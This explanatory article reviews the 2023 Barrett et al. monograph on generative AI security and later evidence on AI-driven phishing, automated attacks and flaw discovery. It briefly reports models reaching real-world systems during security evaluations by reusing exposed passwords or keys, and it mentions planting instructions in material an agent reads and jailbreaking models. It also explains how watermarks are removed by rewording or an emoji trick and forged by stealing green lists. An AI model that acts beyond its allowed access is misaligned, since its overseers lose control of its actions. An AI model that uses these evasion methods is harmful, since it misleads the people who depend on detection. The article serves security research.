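# "Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI" (Barrett et al., 2023)

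## What is the monograph, and how was it made?

*Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI* (2023) is a short research monograph by Clark Barrett, Brad Boyd and 21 colleagues from universities, companies and the US government. It grew out of a one-day workshop that Google, Stanford University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison held in June 2023, about seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The authors discuss how attackers and defenders could use generative AI, and suggest what researchers should work on next.

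### Generative AI and the dual-use dilemma

Generative AI means models that learn the structure of existing data and produce new material of the same kind, such as text, images, sound, video or computer code. Barrett and colleagues borrowed their definition from President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023. They must have added it in revision, because the order came out two months after the monograph's first version. They drew on Wikipedia to define large language models (LLMs). An LLM, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a generative model trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language, including code. They also discuss diffusion models, which typically make images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step.

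The monograph's central idea is the dual-use dilemma, which is that the same technology can be used for both good and harm. Its oldest example is the industrial synthesis of ammonia, which gave farmers modern fertilizers and, the authors write, also led to chemical weapons in World War I (explosives were the more direct military product). They mention the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as examples of how governments have responded to dual-use technologies.

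The monograph's other main example comes from computer security. A company can encrypt its files so that thieves cannot read them, but a ransomware gang can use the same mathematics to lock the company out of its own files and demand payment. Anonymity tools similarly protect ordinary people online but also help attackers hide.

Encryption is a closer parallel to generative AI than chemical manufacturing is. Inspectors can visit a chemical plant, but anyone can copy software, and a request for a persuasive email looks much the same whether it comes from a marketing department or a fraudster. The monograph faces this difficulty in its own recommendations. It recommends better access to open models for universities and small companies, but acknowledges that open models are also easier for adversaries to get.

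### The workshop of June 2023

The workshop took place on June 27, 2023, in Mountain View, California, with some participants joining online. Attendance was by invitation only. On the event's web page, Google, Stanford and UW-Madison's *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2023), the organizers conceded that fraudulent emails and online misinformation were possible before generative AI. Their concern was that the new models might greatly increase the speed and scale of such attacks. They put three questions to the participants:

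- How could attackers make use of generative AI?
- How should security measures change in response?
- Which current and emerging technologies deserve attention from people designing countermeasures?

The program consisted of nine talks and two panels, one on attacks that generative AI makes easy and the other on technologies for countermeasures. Nineteen people gave a talk or sat on a panel, and all of them co-wrote the monograph. The other four authors are Mihai Christodorescu of Google, Somesh Jha and Jihye Choi of Wisconsin, and Amrita Roy Chowdhury of the University of California, San Diego. The monograph is therefore the speakers' own account of what they discussed.

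### Publication and authorship

The authors posted a first version on the preprint server arXiv on August 28, 2023, two months after the workshop. DARPA, the US military research agency where co-author Kathleen Fisher worked, cleared the text the same day. The authors asked readers for comments and promised to address them in later versions. They thanked anonymous reviewers.

The journal *Foundations and Trends in Privacy and Security*, which specializes in long surveys, published the work on December 14, 2023, as an entire 52-page issue. A fourth arXiv version followed on December 29. Its title page is dated January 1, 2024, so the work can appear under either year.

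People usually cite the work as "Barrett et al." because the journal lists the authors alphabetically. Barrett, who is at Stanford, took part in the panel on countermeasures. The corresponding authors are Christodorescu and Khawaja Shams at Google and Jha at Wisconsin. Fourteen of the 23 authors came from the three organizing institutions, including six from Google and six from Stanford.

### How the talks became text

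Much of the monograph closely follows the day's program. Soheil Feizi of the University of Maryland spoke about whether AI-generated text can be reliably detected. Feizi had just written a paper on that question with Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and three others, and Barrett and colleagues rely on it repeatedly in discussing detectors, the programs that judge whether AI made a piece of content. Florian Kerschbaum of the University of Waterloo spoke about watermarks for image generators, hidden signals that make AI output recognizable later. The monograph also draws on Kerschbaum's published work.

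Detection and watermarking take up most of the section on short-term goals, probably partly because two of the nine talks on the program were about these subjects. This emphasis does not show that the authors considered fake content a greater danger than, say, intrusions into computer networks.

Two talks dealt with attacks. Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois presented work on using standard computer security techniques to get LLMs to produce harmful material. The monograph cites Kang's paper in its argument that generative AI makes attacks cheap. Nicholas Carlini of Google gave a talk titled "Baseless speculation on the future of automating attacks with generative models". The closest passage in the monograph describes systems in which several models divide the work of an attack, and it is worded much more confidently than Carlini's title.

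Other talks are reflected just as clearly in the monograph. Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford spoke on the robustness of language models. A passage about models that learn from the output of earlier models is headed "Data feedback loops", which matches the title of a paper Hashimoto wrote with Rohan Taori. Diyi Yang, also of Stanford, covered socially responsible AI. That subject returns in a passage on models' poor grasp of social context and in the first long-term goal, which calls for technical and social measures to work together. Ankur Taly of Google spoke on grounding, which means making a model's statements attributable to an authoritative source. Grounding became the last of the long-term goals.

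The monograph barely covers one of the talks, an overview of catastrophic risks from generative AI by Dan Hendrycks of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks is one of the 23 authors, but the monograph has no section on catastrophic risk and cites none of Hendrycks's own work. Its closest reference to the subject is a sentence on "black swan events", rare shocks that nobody foresaw. It also mentions ChaosGPT, an open-source project whose makers instructed an AI system to "destroy humanity", but as an example of how easily people can get hold of such tools. The monograph gives no reason for the omission, and the omission is not a finding that such risks are small.

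### Structure

Between a short introduction and a shorter conclusion, the monograph has five parts:

- The first describes what models could do in 2023. They could write text for a particular reader, make realistic images and video, draw on technical knowledge, summarize, and keep at tedious work without tiring.
- The part on attacks runs from spear-phishing, which means fraudulent messages tailored to one recipient, to the unpredictability of the models.
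- The part on defenses covers detectors and watermarks, the analysis of suspicious code, penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system in order to find its weak points) and the training of security staff, among other things.
- The short-term goals are for the following one to two years. The authors wanted researchers to find uses for detectors and watermarks that make sense despite their limits, to measure how well LLMs handle code, to get models to write secure code, and to maintain a shared collection of the latest attacks and defenses.
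- The long-term goals are broader. Apart from grounding and the mix of technical and social measures, they include several lines of defense around a model, attention to the fact that people disagree about values, cheaper access to research, and closer cooperation among government, universities and industry.

In discussing attacks, the authors separate how people use generative AI from what is wrong with the models. An LLM that writes a convincing phishing email for someone is working as its developers intended, while a model that invents facts is malfunctioning, whether or not an attacker is involved. The authors call unwanted behaviors like this "GenAI vulnerabilities". "Model weaknesses" is a less confusing name, because a vulnerability in computer security is normally a flaw in a program that lets an attacker break in or do damage.

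The distinction affects who can fix the problem. An email provider can filter phishing messages without changing the model that wrote them. A developer can reduce a model's tendency to make things up, and a company that builds a product on the model can contain it. Both categories apply to agents, which are systems where a model plans and acts through tools such as a browser or a command line. An attacker can use an agent to carry out an attack, or attack somebody else's agent by planting instructions in the material it reads.

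### What kind of evidence it offers

Barrett and colleagues combined the talks with published studies and incidents from the news, and ran no new experiments. The quality of this material varies a good deal. Some of it consists of measurements by academic researchers, including the authors themselves, and some consists of press reports, such as the story of a New York lawyer who filed a document citing six court cases that ChatGPT had made up. For two criminal chatbots, WormGPT and FraudGPT, the authors cite blog posts by security companies, which have a commercial interest in drawing attention to new threats. Such incidents show that something can happen, but they provide little evidence of how often it happens or how much damage it does.

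The monograph acknowledges some of these gaps. It describes what researchers then knew about LLMs' ability to analyze code as anecdotal, and makes a proper study of it a short-term goal. It also says that its lists of attacks and defenses contain what speakers and panelists brought up, and are neither complete nor in order of importance. It attaches no probabilities to the threats, so anyone grading it today can tell whether a predicted kind of attack appeared, but not whether the authors expected it to be common or rare.

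The authors acknowledge in their conclusion that their viewpoint "is biased toward the speakers and attendees of the workshop". They say less about the interests involved. Google, which the monograph lists among the developers of generative AI, co-organized and hosted the workshop and employed six of the authors. DARPA also had a stake, because the authors recommend a public service that would offer the techniques from SemaFor, a DARPA program for detecting manipulated media.

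The recommendations have no obvious pro-industry slant, though. The authors write that developers and providers should be legally liable for what their models do, and they warn about power concentrating in a few technology companies. If affiliation influenced the text, it more likely affected the choice of topics, since the organizers decided whom to invite.

### What the organizers did next

Google, Stanford and UW-Madison held a second workshop under the same title on October 16, 2023, in Reston, Virginia. It covered policy, the limits of alignment (getting models to behave as people intend) and the limits of detection. In the resulting paper, *Securing the Future of GenAI* (May 2024), Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues compare the rules of the European Union, China and the United States with what engineers could deliver. They found the widest gap in alignment, where the field lacked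 a clear metric for ranking models. They also warned that watermarks could not fully meet laws that require labels on AI-made content. (The paper mistakenly dates the first workshop to July 2023.) President Trump revoked one of the policies they examined, Biden's executive order, in January 2025.

Christodorescu and Jha also moderated a panel at the 2024 conference of the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments and laboratories. Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues wrote in their October report on the panel, *The Security Risks of Generative AI* (2024), that the field had no foundational theory for evaluating generative models and that researchers were still building their picture of the threat from the attacks they happened to observe. This helps explain why the monograph does not rank its threats, since its organizers still saw no settled method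 for doing so more than a year later.

By then their attention was shifting from single models to the systems built around them. Christodorescu, Jha, Shams and John Mitchell of Stanford organized a workshop on the security of such systems at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a major academic conference, in May 2024. Earlence Fernandes of the University of California, San Diego, joined them for the 2025 workshop, which was about agents.

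*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), a report on that meeting, followed in December 2025. It examines 11 real attacks on agents and argues that making a model more resistant to attack is useful but often not enough. Its method is more systematic than the monograph's, identifying for each attack the security principle that the system violated and the mechanism that would have stopped it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, San Diego, Wisconsin and four other institutions, goes further and urges designers to treat the model as an untrusted component. IEEE has scheduled the workshop's next listed edition for May 20, 2027, in Montreal.

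## How did it expect attackers and defenders to use AI, and who has gained more?

Barrett and colleagues expected attackers to use generative AI to write more convincing fraudulent messages, to automate break-ins, and to do both with less skill and money. They also discussed deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings and videos). They hoped that defenders would use the same models to find flaws in software, test networks and write safer code. In 2023 most of this was conjecture or rested on small demonstrations. Much better evidence now supports most of their expectations, but attackers have been able to use the technology sooner than defenders.

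### Spear-phishing

*Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI* warned that bad grammar would no longer give phishing emails away, and that a model could use someone's social media posts to write a message tailored to them. Tailored messages had always worked better than mass mailings, but criminals had to research each victim by hand.

Early evidence for the claim was thin. One researcher generated phishing emails for more than 600 members of the UK Parliament for a few cents each, but never sent them. In a laboratory experiment with 112 participants, up to 44% clicked on emails written by OpenAI's GPT-4, compared with up to 79% for emails written by people using psychological techniques.

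*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) describes a far larger test, with 7,741 people at a university, as part of its phishing awareness training. The researchers' software looked each person up on the web, summarized what it found and wrote an email based on the summary. About 10.0% of recipients clicked the link, compared with 3.9% for generic phishing emails and 24.2% for emails personalized by hand. The paper reports a 2.74-fold gain from automatic personalization, while *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where two of the researchers work, gives 2.4.

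The generic emails worked about equally well whether a person or a model wrote them, so fluent writing alone seems to help attackers little. The evidence therefore supports the monograph's point about personal details more than its point about grammar.

Personalization cost about $0.03 per email, or 30 cents per click at a 10% click rate. A person whose emails get a 24.2% click rate would have to research and write each one for about seven cents to match that. The click rate may be higher in practice, because the researchers used only simple models on their own computers and the recipients had already had security training. But the experiment measured clicks, and not every click leads to a stolen password.

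*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI had caught up with human experts. In its experiment, 54% of the people sent fully automated emails clicked, as did 54% of those sent emails by experts and 12% of a control group. But the 101 participants were split into four groups of about 25, so each percentage could easily be off by 20 points, and the study is too small to show whether models now equal experts.

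### Automated attacks

Barrett and colleagues wrote that several models could work together on a cyberattack, with one planning, others scouting the target or running code, and another extracting data. Their example was ChemCrow, a chemistry system that had planned the synthesis of an insect repellent and three catalysts on its own. ChemCrow showed that a model could follow a long plan using tools, but its tasks did not involve breaking into computers.

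Two years later there was still little sign of such attacks outside the laboratory. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, reviewed the evidence and found that most AI-driven attacks on software existed only as research demonstrations. Fraud against people was already happening on a large scale. (Dawn Song of Berkeley co-wrote both this paper and the monograph.)

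This changed in the fall of 2026. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organizations in several sectors had reported attackers using software originally meant for organizations to test their own defenses, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

The FBI followed on December 5 with a warning that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world since at least October, according to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The tools automate every step from the first scan of a target to the theft of data, and the bureau sees a broader shift to "largely automated cyberattacks", according to Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift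 to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. The FBI did not name victims or culprits. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said only that it had handled "numerous" incidents, so the size of the problem is hard to judge.

"Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI" predicted that generative AI would increase the scale, potency and stealth of attacks. The NCSC's account supports the prediction about scale. It is mixed on potency, because the new tools work fast and search exhaustively but exploit only familiar weaknesses, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The prediction about stealth has been wrong so far, because the attacks are noisy and easy to detect, although the NCSC cautions that future tools may be quieter.

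That assessment could soon be out of date. On December 1 the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had not planted a flaw in it for them to find, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The result suggests that models may soon stop depending on familiar weaknesses, although the exercise was not an attack on a live organization.

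### Lower skill and cost

Barrett and colleagues supported their argument about cheap attacks with a 2023 estimate from Kang's paper that using models to write scams and hate speech would likely cost less than using human writers. The three-cent phishing emails in the Czybik study support this. The NCSC attributes the low cost of break-ins to capable open models and to illegal resellers of access to commercial ones.

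The monograph's own evidence was weaker. Its example of greater scale was a flood of AI-written answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The monograph called this a denial-of-service attack, although the answers overwhelmed the site's moderators, not its servers.

Barrett et al. also expected people who could not previously carry out attacks to start doing so, and pointed to criminal chatbots such as FraudGPT, which sold for $200 a month according to Guo and colleagues. The official reports of 2026 focus more on widely available attack software that runs on general-purpose models, and they do not measure its users' skill. The FBI has linked one of the main tools to both criminals and state-sponsored groups, and the state-sponsored groups hardly needed AI to get started. Less skilled people have plausibly begun to carry out attacks, but there is better evidence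 for lower costs.

### Finding flaws in software

"Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI" began its discussion of defenders with Rice's theorem, a mathematical result implying that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a certain way, such as leaking a password. Practical analysis tools therefore miss some flaws or raise false alarms. Criminals make the problem harder with obfuscation, rewriting malicious code so that it does the same thing but is difficult to read.

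Barrett and colleagues suggested training models on pairs of obfuscated and readable code, so that they learn to turn one into the other. They saw some indication that GPT-4 could already do this to a limited extent. Rice's theorem still applies, so no such tool can be right about every program, but it can still be useful.

Progress was uneven at first. Guo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on machine code had beaten older tools at several kinds of reverse engineering, or working out how a program functions without its source code. But the best language models scored only about 30% on PrimeVul, a test of recognizing vulnerable code. The score combines the share of flaws a model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. Guo and colleagues also criticized such tests for mislabeled examples and for showing models too little of the surrounding code.

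DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, announced in August 2023, gave a better idea of what complete systems could do. It asked teams to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final in August 2025, the systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in open-source software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real, previously unknown flaws and produced repairs for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task.

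Governments now use AI in this way on their own networks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that a British pilot project called DROMOS, originally planned for four weeks, found hundreds of potential security problems, some of them critical, in live government systems.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI* also expected models to take over much of the routine work in penetration testing and leave the most difficult flaws to people. Lin, Jones and colleagues tested this in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. Their agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid flaws, and 82% of its reports were correct. Some versions cost $18 an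 hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. However, the AI agents raised more false alarms than people did and struggled with graphical interfaces, and most of the other agents did worse than most of the professionals.

Automated testing can also reach real-world systems, a risk the monograph did not discuss. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did this during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

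The authors also hoped that simulated conversations would help train security staff, and that people and models would share tasks such as labeling data.

### Writing secure code

Barrett and colleagues feared that AI was leading programmers to introduce more security flaws. They cited a 2022 study in which Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, 89 tasks where a programmer could easily introduce such a flaw. About 40% of the 1,689 programs Copilot produced were vulnerable.

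Veracode, which sells tools for securing code, ran a similar test on more than 100 models in 2025 and found security flaws in 45% of the results. The two tests used different tasks, so the figures do not show that models got worse, but they don't suggest much improvement either. Guo and colleagues described another test in which stronger models wrote vulnerable code more often because they were better at completing the task as given. All these results predate the models of late 2026.

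As a remedy, Barrett et al. proposed including security in training, partly through feedback from compilers, the programs that translate source code into a form a computer can run. Compiler feedback probably helps with plain mistakes. But compilers accept a great deal of insecure code, so training also needs tests that look specifically for security flaws.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

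The monograph treats the discovery of flaws as the bottleneck. By late 2026 repair had become the more obvious one.

In November, VulnCheck, a company that tracks software vulnerabilities, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its AI had found. It counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026), which means only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed. Some reports may have been too recent for maintainers to have dealt with them, but the backlog is still a lot of work for them, and many are volunteers.

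The same is happening across the industry. By mid-November, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, and this share has hardly changed. If it holds, the number of exploited flaws will also roughly double.

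Higher counts of recorded flaws are partly good news, because the flaws already existed and developers can now remove them. The maintainers of Linux fixed more than a thousand in one month. But a fix doesn't protect organizations until they install it, and meanwhile it can show attackers where to look. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospitals to install fixes. According to the NCSC's annual review, even state-linked hackers often exploited flaws that already had fixes.

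### Does the attacker need only one flaw?

In a footnote, Barrett and colleagues quote an old security adage that "defenders play with universal quantifiers and attackers play with existential quantifiers", meaning that a defender must deal with every flaw, while an attacker needs just one.

Suppose, for example, that a system has 100 flaws, that the defender has a 95% chance of finding and fixing each one, and that the attacker independently has a 95% chance of finding each one. The attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker finds it and the defender misses it, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.95, or 4.75%. The chance that the attacker can use at least one of the 100 flaws is 1 − (1 − 0.0475)^100, or about 99%. If the defender's chance of fixing each flaw rises to 99.9%, the attacker's chance falls to about 9%. Reducing it to 1% requires the defender to fix each flaw with a probability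 of about 99.99%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the two sides search independently. If they find exactly the same flaws and the defender fixes them first, the attacker gains nothing, even though the defender still misses 5%. It therefore matters whether attackers and defenders who use similar models find similar flaws. Guo and colleagues hypothesize that they may not, because a model's output is partly random. The defender's speed matters just as much, because finding the same flaws doesn't help if the defender takes a year to install the repair.

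The adage also holds only if one flaw is enough to do serious damage. The FBI describes recent attacks that chain several small configuration mistakes until the attacker controls the system. A defender can stop such an attack by blocking any one step, which is a good reason to build several layers of defense instead of relying on perfect software.

### Who gains more?

Barrett and colleagues left open which side would gain in the long run, and predicted only "several years of unpredictability and uncertainty". Guo and colleagues were more definite. They argued that attackers would benefit more in the short term, for several reasons:

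- Many defensive tools also help attackers. A program that finds flaws so that a company can fix them will find the same flaws for a thief.
- Mistakes cost defenders more. An attacker can simply retry a failed attack, but a faulty repair may break a working system, so somebody has to check it first.
- Attackers value scale, which AI provides, whereas defenders need reliability, which it often lacks.
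- Cheaper attacks make defense more expensive, and small organizations may have to give up some of their protections.

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, came to a similar conclusion in September 2026. According to Martin, Chismon said that attackers get a clear signal of success, because a break-in either works or fails, and automated tools do well with such signals. Defensive work often has no comparable signal. It also takes place on live systems, so a person has to consider each action and take responsibility for it.

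The FBI's advice in December points to a partial solution. The FBI recommends that basic containment, such as canceling stolen passwords and isolating affected machines, run automatically, with staff reviewing the response afterwards. These steps are usually easy to reverse, and reversibility is one of the criteria the NCSC recommends for deciding what to automate. Repairs to important systems are riskier to automate.

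So far, events fit the paper's short-term prediction, as attackers seem to have benefited sooner. Defenders have found far more flaws than before, but they have to wait for fixes to be tested and installed, while attackers can use AI right away. This is only a judgment about timing. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much damage AI-assisted attacks have done or how much AI-assisted defense has prevented.

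Guo and colleagues thought the balance could later shift toward defenders if several conditions were met. Defenders would need early access to the best models, and AI would have to write repairs that other software could check automatically. Developers would also have to build more systems with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. This has required a lot of skilled labor. The proofs for seL4, a small operating-system core, took specialists tens of person-years. Harsher penalties for attackers could also help.

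In its 2026 annual review, the NCSC also expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage" in the longer term, because they control their systems and can monitor and change them, as Martin reported. But it added that this advantage "is not a given" and depends on investment and careful adoption.

Forecasts about AI and security can go out of date quickly. In 2025 Guo and colleagues left attacks on cryptography out of their analysis because they considered them beyond AI's abilities at the time, though perhaps not permanently. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms, which gives defenders a head start. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer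 US standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected. Organizations will still need time to replace the older algorithms, and both companies aim to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027.

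## Can AI-made content be reliably detected or watermarked?

In May 2023 a picture that seemed to show an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter. There had been no explosion, and the picture was probably AI-generated. Barrett and colleagues reprinted it as an example of how generative AI can mislead people. They feared that readers who cannot tell where content comes from would believe mass-produced falsehoods that serve somebody's interests.

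A Twitter user exposed the picture by pointing out physically implausible details and the absence of any other photos of the event. Better image generators avoid implausible details, but the absence of other photos remains a clue. "Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI" suggested a similar check for social media posts, comparing their text, images and video for contradictions.

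"Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI" mostly discusses detectors and watermarks that work on a single text or image. These can be accurate on unaltered AI output, but in 2023 they failed when people deliberately reworded it. They still fail this way on text in 2026, even though the European Union now requires AI companies to mark their systems' output.

### Four kinds of detector

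The monograph divides detectors into four groups:

- **Trained classifiers** learn from examples of human and AI-made content. OpenAI trained one in 2019 to recognize text from its GPT-2 model. Developers have to retrain such a classifier for each new model.
- **Statistical tests** need no training of their own. DetectGPT, for example, makes small changes to a passage and checks whether a language model then rates it as less probable, which is typical of text that the model wrote itself. These tests work best with access to that model.
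- **Lookup in stored outputs** requires a company to keep everything its model writes and search it for passages with a similar meaning. This copes with simple rewording, but storing users' conversations is a serious privacy problem.
- **Watermarks** are hidden signals that a developer adds while the model is producing the content.

Barrett and colleagues considered watermarks among the most promising options, and seven companies, including Google, had just promised to use them.

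### How a text watermark works

The best-known scheme comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would fit. The watermark changes this process slightly:

1. The software uses the previous token to set the starting point of a random number generator.
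2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The same previous token always produces the same lists.
3. The software adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token.
4. The model picks the next token using the new scores.

The bonus affects the model's choice only where several tokens fit about equally well. After "Barack", the token "Obama" is so much more likely than any other that the model will choose it even if it is red. Readers notice nothing, but the text contains more green tokens than it would by chance.

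To find the watermark, a detector recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. It needs the rule for making the lists, but not the model. It then calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where G is the number of green tokens, T is the length of the text and γ is the share of green tokens expected by chance. The result is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds the chance level.

If each word is one token and γ = 0.25, a human author would use about 50 green words in a 200-word text. If the text has 90, z is about 6.5, which practically never happens by chance. If somebody rewords the text and only 60 green words remain, z falls to about 1.6. A false positive rate of 1% requires a z of at least 2.33, or 65 green words, so the detector misses the reworded text.

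Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 4, which wrongly flags about three human texts in 100,000. In their test on a small model, this threshold still caught 98.4% of watermarked 200-token passages. Most of the misses were predictable passages, such as text the model had memorized, where the watermark can influence few choices.

Light editing does little damage to a watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a text of 1,000 tokens, all of them green, with half the vocabulary on the green list and half on the red. An attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens can turn at most 400 red, because each change also affects the list for the next token. That leaves z at about 6.3. Rewording the whole text does far more damage. An attacker can also ask the model to put an emoji after every word, then delete the emojis. Each word's green list depended on the emoji before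 it, so the detector now checks the words against the wrong lists.

### The contest between designer and attacker

Barrett and colleagues describe watermark removal as a game like those used in cryptography. The designer gives the attacker watermarked content, and the attacker wins by returning an altered version in which the detector no longer finds the watermark.

If any change is allowed, an attacker can always remove a watermark by replacing the text with something else, such as a page of Shakespeare. Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker has limited computing power and prove that breaking their system would require solving a very hard problem, but nobody had such a proof for watermarks. The monograph therefore suggests requiring the altered version to resemble the original. Designers can then measure how much similarity an attacker has to give up to remove the watermark. This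 measure should reflect what the attacker wants. For example, if a text is meant to insult someone, an attack fails if it removes the insult along with the watermark.

A failed attack is weak evidence that a watermark is robust, because a stronger attack may succeed. Attacks designed for a particular watermark can be especially powerful. Designers therefore have to look for the best possible attack on their own watermarks, and "Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI" reports that designers often do this badly.

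### What rewording does to detection

The monograph's main evidence comes from Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, the work that Feizi presented at the workshop. They used a second AI model to reword watermarked passages of about 300 tokens, and then to reword the results again. According to the monograph, five rounds reduced the detection rate from 97% to 15%, at a false positive rate of 1%. (A later version of the paper gives 99.3% and 9.7%.)

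Suppose that a website checks 1,000 texts, of which 100 are AI-made and carry the watermark:

| | Before rewording | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made texts detected | 97 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Human texts wrongly flagged | 9 of 900 | 9 of 900 |
| Share of flagged texts that are human | 8% | 38% |

The number of false alarms stays the same because the human texts have not changed. But false alarms now make up more than a third of the flagged texts, so a flag is much weaker evidence that a text is AI-made.

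Rewording made the passages somewhat worse. Human raters gave 89% of them at least four points out of five for grammar and general quality, but only 70% scored that high for preserving the content. A spammer would probably accept this loss more readily than someone forging a news article.

Rewording also weakened the other kinds of detector. Five rounds reduced the lookup method's accuracy from 100% to below 60%, and one round left DetectGPT only somewhat better than guessing. OpenAI's classifier still caught about 92% of texts after one round with a simple rewording model. Sadasivan and colleagues suspect it did well partly because its training data included human articles like those in the test.

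For images, developers can train a neural network to find a watermark even after certain alterations. Attackers with access to the network can still search for tiny changes to an image that cause detection errors.

Watermarks are harder to remove from longer texts. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), a follow-up to *A Watermark for Large Language Models* by the same group, tested watermarked text that people had heavily reworded. The detector could still recognize it after about 800 tokens on average, with a false positive rate of one in 100,000, because people tend to keep fragments of the original. The formula also shows why length helps. In the example above, 30% of the words were still green after rewording. That is too few to detect the watermark in a text of 200 words, but the same share gives a z of 2.33 in a text of 410 words, a length that social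 media posts rarely reach.

### Is there a mathematical limit?

Sadasivan and colleagues also derived a limit that applies to every possible detector:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector scores a random AI-made text higher than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. TV, the total variation distance between human and AI-made text, is the largest possible difference between the two sources' probabilities of producing a text in a given set. It ranges from 0 if the sources are identical to 1 if they never produce the same text.

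The bound follows from the definition of TV. For any detector, the share of AI texts it catches can exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV. If TV is 0.5, the best possible AUROC is 0.875. If TV is 0.1, it is 0.595, which is little better than guessing, and a detector with a 1% false positive rate can then catch at most 11% of AI texts.

The monograph calls this an "impossibility result", but it rules out good detection only if TV is small. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that TV would shrink as models improved. Their evidence came from artificial data and from versions of GPT-2, since TV is extremely hard to measure for real text. Newer models may write more fluently without writing more like people. For example, Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) mentions that AI models use the word "quietly" unexpectedly often. Watermarking is also designed to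 increase TV, so the bound allows good detection of watermarked text until somebody rewords it.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector often has more than one text to examine. If the texts are independent and come from the same source, the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and AI collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of texts grows. The number needed for reliable detection grows with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single text, so a TV of 0.1 requires on the order of 100 texts and a TV of 0.05 requires four times as many.

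Their example is a possible Twitter bot with hundreds of posts. The argument doesn't help a teacher with a single short essay, and it weakens if a person mixes AI-made posts with their own. A longer text can also provide more evidence, but *Who Wrote This?* (2026), an introduction to the mathematics of detection, cautions that the basic bound does not guarantee that errors disappear as a text gets longer. Both results are correct. Reliable detection is much more plausible for an account or a long document than for one short message.

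### Forged watermarks and false accusations

An attacker may also want to add a watermark, for instance to make hate speech look like the work of GPT-4 and embarrass OpenAI. Barrett and colleagues thought this would be hard if the watermark used a secret key.

They were too optimistic, at least about simple schemes. Sadasivan and colleagues had already forged Kirchenbauer's watermark without knowing how the software made its lists. The team queried a watermarked model a million times, recorded which words tended to follow which, and estimated the green lists for 181 common words. A person could use these lists to write text that the detector classified as the model's. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes "watermark stealing", in which attackers work out a watermark's pattern and use it to remove or forge the mark.

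Lookup detectors are even easier to trick. A malicious teacher could ask a model to reword a student's essay. The company would store the result, and its detector would then match the student's original to it.

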